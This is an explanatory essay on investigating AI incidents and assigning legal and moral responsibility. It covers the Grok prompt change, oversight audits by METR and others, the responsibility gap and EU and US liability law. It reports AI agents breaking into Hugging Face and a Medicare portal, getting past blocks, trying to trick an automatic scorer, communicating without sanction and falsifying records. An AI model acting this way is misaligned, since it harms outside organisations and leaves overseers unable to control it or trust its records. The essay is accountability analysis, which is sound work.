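In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, which it said "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (quoted by Ezell and colleagues).

Outsiders could verify part of this. Many of Grok's replies were public, so anyone could see that it raised the subject without being asked and that this behaviour appeared suddenly. A change to the prompt could explain the suddenness, because it takes effect without any training. But so could a switch to another model, or a change in what the company's software adds to the input. Asking Grok for its instructions would not have settled the question, because a model can invent an answer.

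xAI said the change to the prompt was unauthorised, which matters a great deal for blame, but nobody outside the company could check who had made it or whether a manager had approved it. The model's weights contain no record of this, so even white-box access would not have helped. An investigator would have needed the company's edit history and interviews with its staff.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts. Given the text before and after such a change, and access to the same model, an outsider could ask the same questions under both versions. If only the new version made Grok change the subject, the edit would be enough to explain the behaviour. The outsider would still have to trust that the published text was the one in use.

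### Who broke into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know which model the agent ran on. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the agent had done to its servers, but it lacked the prompts and written reasoning that would have shown where the agent came from.

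*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity. On 20 July, the company found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it announced this the next day. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had held the records all along, but its monitoring had not alerted the researchers running the test.

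Hugging Face alone could hardly have identified the model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Tests that compare a suspect model's outputs with those of a possible source would not have helped, because nobody outside OpenAI could query the prototype.

OpenAI's report also offers a partial explanation. The agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible. About 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came from the hardest 22%. Difficulty probably contributed, although agents that are stuck on a task also have more time to discuss it. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not disclose the agents' prompt. Without it, outsiders cannot test how much of the agents' persistence came from their instructions.

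OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, was from the nonprofit Redwood Research. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

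*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a review by three unpaid investigators. They received about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7 to 13 July, with the agents' chains of thought. Their agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's own investigation. The agents under investigation had falsified parts of some records. The reviewers also had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt said the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

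Even with this limited access, the reviewers could correct a common explanation of the intrusion. They found that the agents could already produce answers to the test, and that the agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Media accounts had described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the answers. The intrusion itself was compatible with both explanations, so the reviewers needed the transcripts to judge which was more likely. Written reasoning is fairly good evidence of an agent's motives when the plan is as long as this one.

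The reviewers could not establish why the agents were inclined to behave like this. OpenAI has said that its agents had been communicating in unsanctioned ways during training since May, but the agreement excluded those earlier incidents from the review. Forlini quotes OpenAI's finding that unintended communication "rose sharply over the course of training". If training had rewarded it, the evidence would be in the incidents that the reviewers did not examine.

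### What a root-cause investigation needs

METR has proposed that AI companies systematically record such incidents, and that independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the company's work in depth. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. The table lists the access METR considers necessary and what an investigator could do with it.

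| Access | Use |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | Reproducing the behaviour and varying the prompt |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Reconstructing the order of events |
| Interviews with staff | Learning about decisions that no log recorded |
| Classifiers run over the training data | Counting similar incidents during training |
| Training-data ablations | Testing whether the behaviour disappears when part of the data is removed |

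A classifier here is a language model that reads training records and answers a written question about each, such as whether the agent ignored a restriction. Counting the answers shows how often a behaviour occurred in training, but not whether training encouraged it. To establish that, an investigator would also need the training scores, which OpenAI used when it traced the goblins.

An ablation, which means retraining a model without some of its data, is the most direct test on the list, provided that the investigator also tries removing random data for comparison. METR suggests ablations for especially thorough investigations and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The three reviewers at OpenAI had transcripts and spoke with staff, but they could not run the main model, and their agreement did not cover its training.

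Anthropic has offered METR broader access. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which one of its models had attacked a real organisation during a test that accidentally gave the model internet access. Its earlier review of 141,006 test sessions, carried out after the Hugging Face intrusion, had missed the set containing this one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that Anthropic engaged METR to investigate for an initial eight weeks. METR would get transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. No results seem to be public yet.

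Anthropic's preliminary account of the fourth incident shows what METR would have to check. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that when the model was questioned later, 79% of its answers described the target as built for the exercise, and the rest described it as a real machine that was still part of the exercise. The reasoning the model wrote during the attack is better evidence than these later answers, and it considered that the target might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. Both the answers and the reasoning suggest a mistaken belief, but neither explains what in training made the model so slow to question that belief.

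In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees. They received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. Anthropic gave up its right to block their publications, but it can still ask them to remove some kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

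OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones argues that the terms fall short of the promise because OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons.

Apollo's assessment will examine, among other claims, the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. According to the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months with selected models, saved copies from training, and relevant training data. If OpenAI decides what counts as relevant, a finding that supports the claim will apply only to the material OpenAI selected. Apollo can publish what employees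 tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused.

### What developers have to disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic arranged these investigations voluntarily. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. But Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk, and that the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, say that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They propose a federal body modelled on the one that investigates air crashes, with the power to compel documents and testimony.

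Other rules cover training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the official template, providers name large public datasets and list the internet domains that supplied the most material. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including where the data came from, when it was collected and whether it contains personal information.

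A summary of this kind might confirm that a developer used a particular website, which could help someone who suspects that a chatbot learned an error there. It would rarely identify a single document. It would not have explained the goblins, which began with a reward signal, or Grok's change of subject, which xAI attributed to a prompt.

The AI Act also requires companies to keep some records that they need not publish. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that high-risk systems must record events automatically, in enough detail to reconstruct how the system functioned. Providers must keep the logs and report serious incidents, and a company that deploys such a system must inform the provider and the authorities about them. These rules would help the advisory firm in the invented case more than its clients. They do not yet define anything like version attestation, and the EU has postponed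 the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

Voluntary disclosure seems to be declining. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores leading developers out of 100 for what they reveal. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, and training data was among the subjects companies revealed least about. The editions used different questions and covered different companies, so the size of the drop is uncertain. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) also describes companies becoming less open about their data and models as competition grows, although some still publish part of this information.

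Besides avoiding embarrassment, developers have privacy and security reasons for secrecy. Training data can include personal information. Goyal and colleagues note that even people who can only send prompts to a model have extracted training data, copied the model's abilities into other models and bypassed its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that deeper access could expose valuable or security-critical material to leaks, theft or sabotage.

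Anthropic gave another reason in November 2026, after METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked showing others how to go faster, which would increase the dangers METR was worried about.

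These arguments are stronger against publishing the evidence than against showing it to an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes secure environments where auditors can run tests but cannot take anything away. But then everyone else has to trust the auditor. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

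## Who answers when the cause cannot be traced

Even a good investigation may not show why an AI system behaved as it did, and somebody may still have been hurt. That person can be left without redress in two ways. Somebody may be at fault, but no one can prove who. Or the cause may be clear but no one is at fault, because nobody could have foreseen or prevented what the system did. Courts have long experience with the first problem, while philosophers have written more about the second, which they call the responsibility gap.

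### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, reduce his argument to two premises and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows:

1. People often cannot predict or control what a learning system does.
2. A person is morally responsible for what a system does only if that person can sufficiently predict and control it.
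3. So when a learning system acts beyond anyone's prediction and control, no person is responsible for what it does.

Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning while in use. Most chatbots don't, but the first premise can still apply to them, because training produces behaviour that nobody specified. The conclusion also doesn't depend on missing evidence. If an investigator traced a harmful answer to one batch of fine-tuning data, the developer could still say nobody could have known what those examples would do.

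Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, disputes the first premise. He argues that whoever decides to use a system must have reasons to think it fit for the purpose, and that other people can examine those reasons without understanding every calculation inside it. In one of his examples, a lender's model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. The lender should find this out through testing and reject the model, because dressing well doesn't make anyone creditworthy. Kroll calls it "malpractice" to deploy an inadequate system, and compares this with medicine, where doctors can't foresee every outcome but can still be punished for falling below the standard of care.

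The argument fits the lender better than OpenAI's sycophantic update, which had good test results. Kroll could answer that the company had some warning, because some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the first developer to fine-tune a model on insecure code, before anyone had published on emergent misalignment, would have had no comparable warning that the model might start praising Nazis.

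That developer can no longer use that excuse. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, argues that being unable to predict every output does not remove responsibility for known kinds of failure, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. He would look for human choices in the system's objective, training and deployment, in the user's instructions, and in the care taken afterwards. If he is right, the responsibility gap shrinks a little whenever someone documents a new kind of failure.

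Ezio Di Nucci rejects the second premise. In his view, whoever chose to delegate the task remains responsible, and that person controlled the choice even if they didn't control the result. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital that uses software to allocate scarce resources by weighted lottery. The hospital's staff are as responsible for the outcome as if they had thrown darts at a dartboard weighted the same way.

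Lang and colleagues open their paper with a harder case for Di Nucci. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign. He defers to the system, and the patient dies. He chose to defer, but he had disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so it is difficult to say what he should have done differently. Some philosophers would say that nobody did wrong, since the system met the accepted standard of accuracy. Lang and colleagues want the clinicians, the hospital, the programmers and their company each to accept some responsibility voluntarily, even for harm that they are not strictly to blame for. That would give the patient's family somebody to turn to, although a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to refuse.

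Sharing responsibility also brings back the problem of many hands. Coeckelbergh (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that agreeing to distribute responsibility does not settle how to distribute it. We may not know who contributed what or when, and some contributors have an interest in misrepresenting their part.

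Coeckelbergh therefore pays more attention to the people affected, who may demand reasons from whoever used the system. The duty to give reasons seems to hold even when the technical cause is unknown. A bank that cannot say why its model rejected an applicant can still tell her why it uses the model, how it tested it and who can reverse the decision. She could contest those answers, though they would not compensate her for a wrongful refusal.

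### The dispute over "rogue" agents

In 2026, the same argument reached politicians and regulators. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching public spending on health care broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* reports that the agent had run into blocks while looking for information. The portal held aggregate figures and was separate from the systems holding individual claims. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI did not detect the breach until August and told the government in September, through a public email inbox.

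The Australian prime minister's office blamed "a rogue AI agent" in a release quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Models from Meta and Google also intruded on outside systems during tests run by the contractor Irregular. Using a contractor adds another possible source of the fault, because the developer trains the model but someone else may decide what it can access during the test.

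People who examined such incidents named different causes. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face intrusion to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", as quoted in Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). After agents took unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said that it had misconfigured some tasks, making them difficult or impossible to complete as intended.

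Security specialists tended to look at how people had set up the system around the model. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable, interviewed in TechRadar's *'Calling an AI agent "rogue" is a dangerous way of deflecting blame'* (2026), blamed poor engineering and said that the word "rogue" gives companies a convenient scapegoat. Loris Degioanni of Sysdig, another security company, told Live Science that much of what looks like autonomy is an agent filling in gaps that people left in its instructions.

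Alignment researchers, who study how to make systems pursue the objectives their developers intended, are more interested in why the model took a forbidden shortcut at all. METR's questions about reinforcement learning address this. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept both kinds of diagnosis. The Indian Express reports that they had expected companies to implement basic controls better and now call for better alignment as well as stronger safeguards. They do not think people are losing control of AI, because the agents were still working on assigned tasks and humans could intervene.

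These explanations can all be true of the same event. Suppose an agent breaks into a website only if its task is nearly impossible, its training has made it inclined to get round obstacles, and its network connection lets it reach the site. Removing any of these conditions would prevent the intrusion, so each is a but-for cause. People disagree partly because they work on different parts of the system and would fix different things.

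An investigator could test how much each condition matters by giving another model the same task and network access, or by giving the original model a task it could complete honestly. AISI's figures don't establish how much each one matters. Agents took no unsanctioned action in 112 of its runs, but not all of its tasks were misconfigured.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, objects to treating AI agents as independent actors. On 25 September he said that he would resist describing them as things that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". According to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, he argued that when a tool does what somebody tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that audit trails had shown the systems following instructions.

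This is a reasonable view of liability, because a company can be answerable for an agent whether or not the agent has aims of its own. But it doesn't fully describe what happened. By the available accounts, nobody told the Medicare agent to break into a portal, and its instructions explain what it was looking for but not why it kept going after it was blocked. An engineer who thought the agent was just following instructions might correct the wording of the task without fixing the model's tendency to get around obstacles.

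Petra Molnar, a lawyer at York University's Refugee Law Lab, told The Indian Express that companies describe an AI system in whichever way suits them, calling it autonomous when the harm is spectacular and a mere tool that somebody misused when the harm is mundane. She calls this "responsibility laundering". Dickinson Wright, a law firm, gives an example of a company shifting responsibility to users. One large provider's updated terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term would normally bind only the customers who agreed to it, so a stranger whose server was attacked could still sue the provider.

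### Crimes without a criminal

Missing fault causes the most trouble in criminal law, because many offences require intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that American hacking laws are poorly suited to agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to have accessed a computer intentionally, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*. A company that asked only for research did not intend a break-in, and the agent is not a person. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston, quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, warns that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted.

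It is unclear whether the Medicare intrusion fell into such a gap. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law. But it also reports that the police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, which is little evidence either way about whether there was one.

Australia's government has accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence that would avoid the question of intent. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit the offence if an AI model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent this. A prosecutor would need to show what the model did and what the company had done beforehand, but not why the model misbehaved. The responsible minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer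 was loaded".

### How courts manage without a traced cause

Civil claims for compensation usually don't require proof of intent, but in most common-law countries the injured person must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If one of three companies must have caused the harm and the evidence points equally to each, the probability for each is about 33%, so the injured person loses against all three.

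American courts faced this difficulty long before AI. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that his shot had not caused the injury, and since neither could, both were liable. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), many companies had made a drug to the same formula, and it had harmed the daughters of women who took it. The same court allowed a daughter who couldn't identify which company had made the drug her mother took to claim from several of them, each paying in proportion to its share of the market.

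These solutions transfer only partly to AI. Both hunters had been careless and the pills were interchangeable, whereas the vendor, the base-model developer and the software firm behind the lettings chatbot did different things, and each may have been reasonably careful. There is also no equivalent of market share for measuring how much a set of forum posts contributed to an answer.

Strict liability makes the producer of a defective product pay even without proof of carelessness. The National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* sets out the case for a similar rule for AI agents, on the grounds that developers and deployers create the risk, control the safeguards and hold the evidence. It also lists the difficult questions a court would have to decide: whether an agent is a product or a service, what counts as a defect in something designed to act autonomously, and which companies in the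 chain should be liable.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has answered some of these questions in advance. Directive 2024/2853 replaces its 1985 product liability rules and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the old rules.

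The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But the directive provides several ways to do this without tracing the cause through the model's weights. In a hypothetical case, a learned model in a diabetes app recommends an insulin dose, and a user who follows the advice ends up in hospital.

She first presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her medical records and a screenshot of the dose. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, perhaps its test results, logs and reports of similar incidents. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the material in an understandable form, which gives some help to people who lack the technical skill to read it.

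The court must presume certain facts in the following situations.

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose the evidence |
| A defect | The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage |
| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
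| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical or scientific reasons, and the claimant shows that what she cannot prove is likely |

The last row matters most for opaque systems. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain how an AI system works internally to prove the link. The user of the diabetes app would not have to do that. She could instead show that the dose was far outside medical guidelines and that other users had received similar recommendations.

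The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It might use the pump's records to show that she received a different dose from the one the app recommended, or show that an infection would have put her in hospital anyway. Saying that it doesn't know why the model recommended that dose would not be enough. Under ordinary rules of proof, the claimant is at a disadvantage when the cause is unknown, but these presumptions shift that disadvantage to the company.

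If several companies are liable for the same damage, the person harmed can recover the full amount from any of them without waiting for the companies to agree on how to divide the cost. The companies still have to divide it among themselves, which is the problem Shapley values were meant to solve. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and that could include the developer of a base model.

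National law will affect how much the presumptions help. The directive doesn't define "likely" as a probability. In Ireland, a civil claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not, so the last presumption may add little unless "likely" means less than that. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, so the same presumption could decide the case there.

A company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence is close to a legal version of Matthias's argument. It might have protected the first developer to train a model on insecure code, but it probably would not protect one who did so in 2027. The directive lets member states remove the defence in some circumstances, so people harmed by the same failure could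 be compensated in one country but not in another.

Only people can claim under the directive, not companies or governments, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data that they didn't use professionally. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government could have used it. Nor could the tenant who followed the lettings chatbot's advice and lost her home, because her loss is purely financial. The directive also may not cover bad advice that leads to physical injury. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product, and it is not yet clear whether courts will treat a chatbot that recommends a poisonous mushroom as faulty software or as mere information.

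A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap. It covered claims based on fault, including those about discrimination. It would have let courts presume that a company's breach of a duty of care had caused an AI system's output, if the link was reasonably likely and the output had caused the damage. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. National rules of proof therefore still govern these claims.

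### Causation in American lawsuits

In the United States, the Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Stanciuc describes two proposals in Congress that would go further. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

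In the meantime, plaintiffs have to rely on older law. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents, alleging a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. KALW's *State Attorney General Rob Bonta sues Open AI* (2026) describes 80 incidents in which agents gained access to outside networks. NPR's account, quoted in Celebitchy's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risk from automated agents*, gives a weaker allegation, that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

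California chose claims that may not require it to show what in the model's training led to the attacks. It can argue that testing such agents without adequate safeguards was dangerous and that OpenAI misled the public about the danger. OpenAI's reply does not address the cause either, but if every laboratory has the same problem, OpenAI could argue that the fault lies more in the state of the technology than in its own conduct.

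Causation is disputed much more directly in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old boy filed in California in August 2025 after his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT's design fostered dependence and that the chatbot contributed to his death. OpenAI responded that November that his misuse of the product caused or contributed to the harm, and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct or product was a substantial factor in the harm, not whether it was the only one. Even so, the parties disagree about what would have happened without the chatbot. No experiment can settle that, although OpenAI could retrain a model to find out what a reward signal had contributed to its behaviour.

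### Cost and fairness

When claimants can prove their case more easily, some companies will pay for harm they did not cause. Suppose 100 people fall ill after using the same product and each loses €10,000. The product caused 40 of the illnesses, but nobody can tell which 40.

| Rule | The company pays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each claimant must show that the product was the more likely cause | Nothing | 40 people whom the product harmed get nothing |
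| The court presumes causation and the company cannot rebut it | €1,000,000 | The company pays €600,000 for illnesses it did not cause |
| The company pays each person 40% of the loss | €400,000 | The total is right, but every individual payment is wrong |

No rule of proof can remove the error, because no rule can supply the missing information. Lawmakers can only decide who bears the error. The EU's directive does not use proportional payments, and national courts would have to decide whether a probability of 40% could ever count as "likely".

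When nobody can trace the cause, the claimant cannot prove her case, but the defendant may also be unable to defend itself, as OpenAI's tentative account of the sycophantic update suggests. Kroll would probably have little sympathy, since a company decides what to test and record before it releases a product. That reply is weaker for a small firm that rents its model, because the firm could be liable for the finished product while knowing almost nothing about how the supplier trained the model. It might recover the money from the supplier afterwards, if their contract allows it.

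The main economic objection to liability is that it could discourage useful products. Ferguson himself made this argument in 2024, as an FTC commissioner. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he opposed penalising Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, and warned that punishing a developer for what others might do with a general-purpose tool would deter innovation. His position on agents is compatible with that argument, because nobody outside OpenAI misused the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A rule like Trahan's would be harder to reconcile with it, since even a careful developer would have to pay.

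Supporters of strict liability usually argue that a developer can buy insurance and include the premium in its prices, while a stranger harmed by an agent had no part in the transaction. Montel expects insurers to play a large role, because developers would have to build in limits and monitoring if insurers refused to cover agents without them. An insurer can base a premium on how often incidents happen and how much they cost, without knowing what in the training caused them. But insurers would have only a short record of incidents involving agents, and every new model could change the risk.
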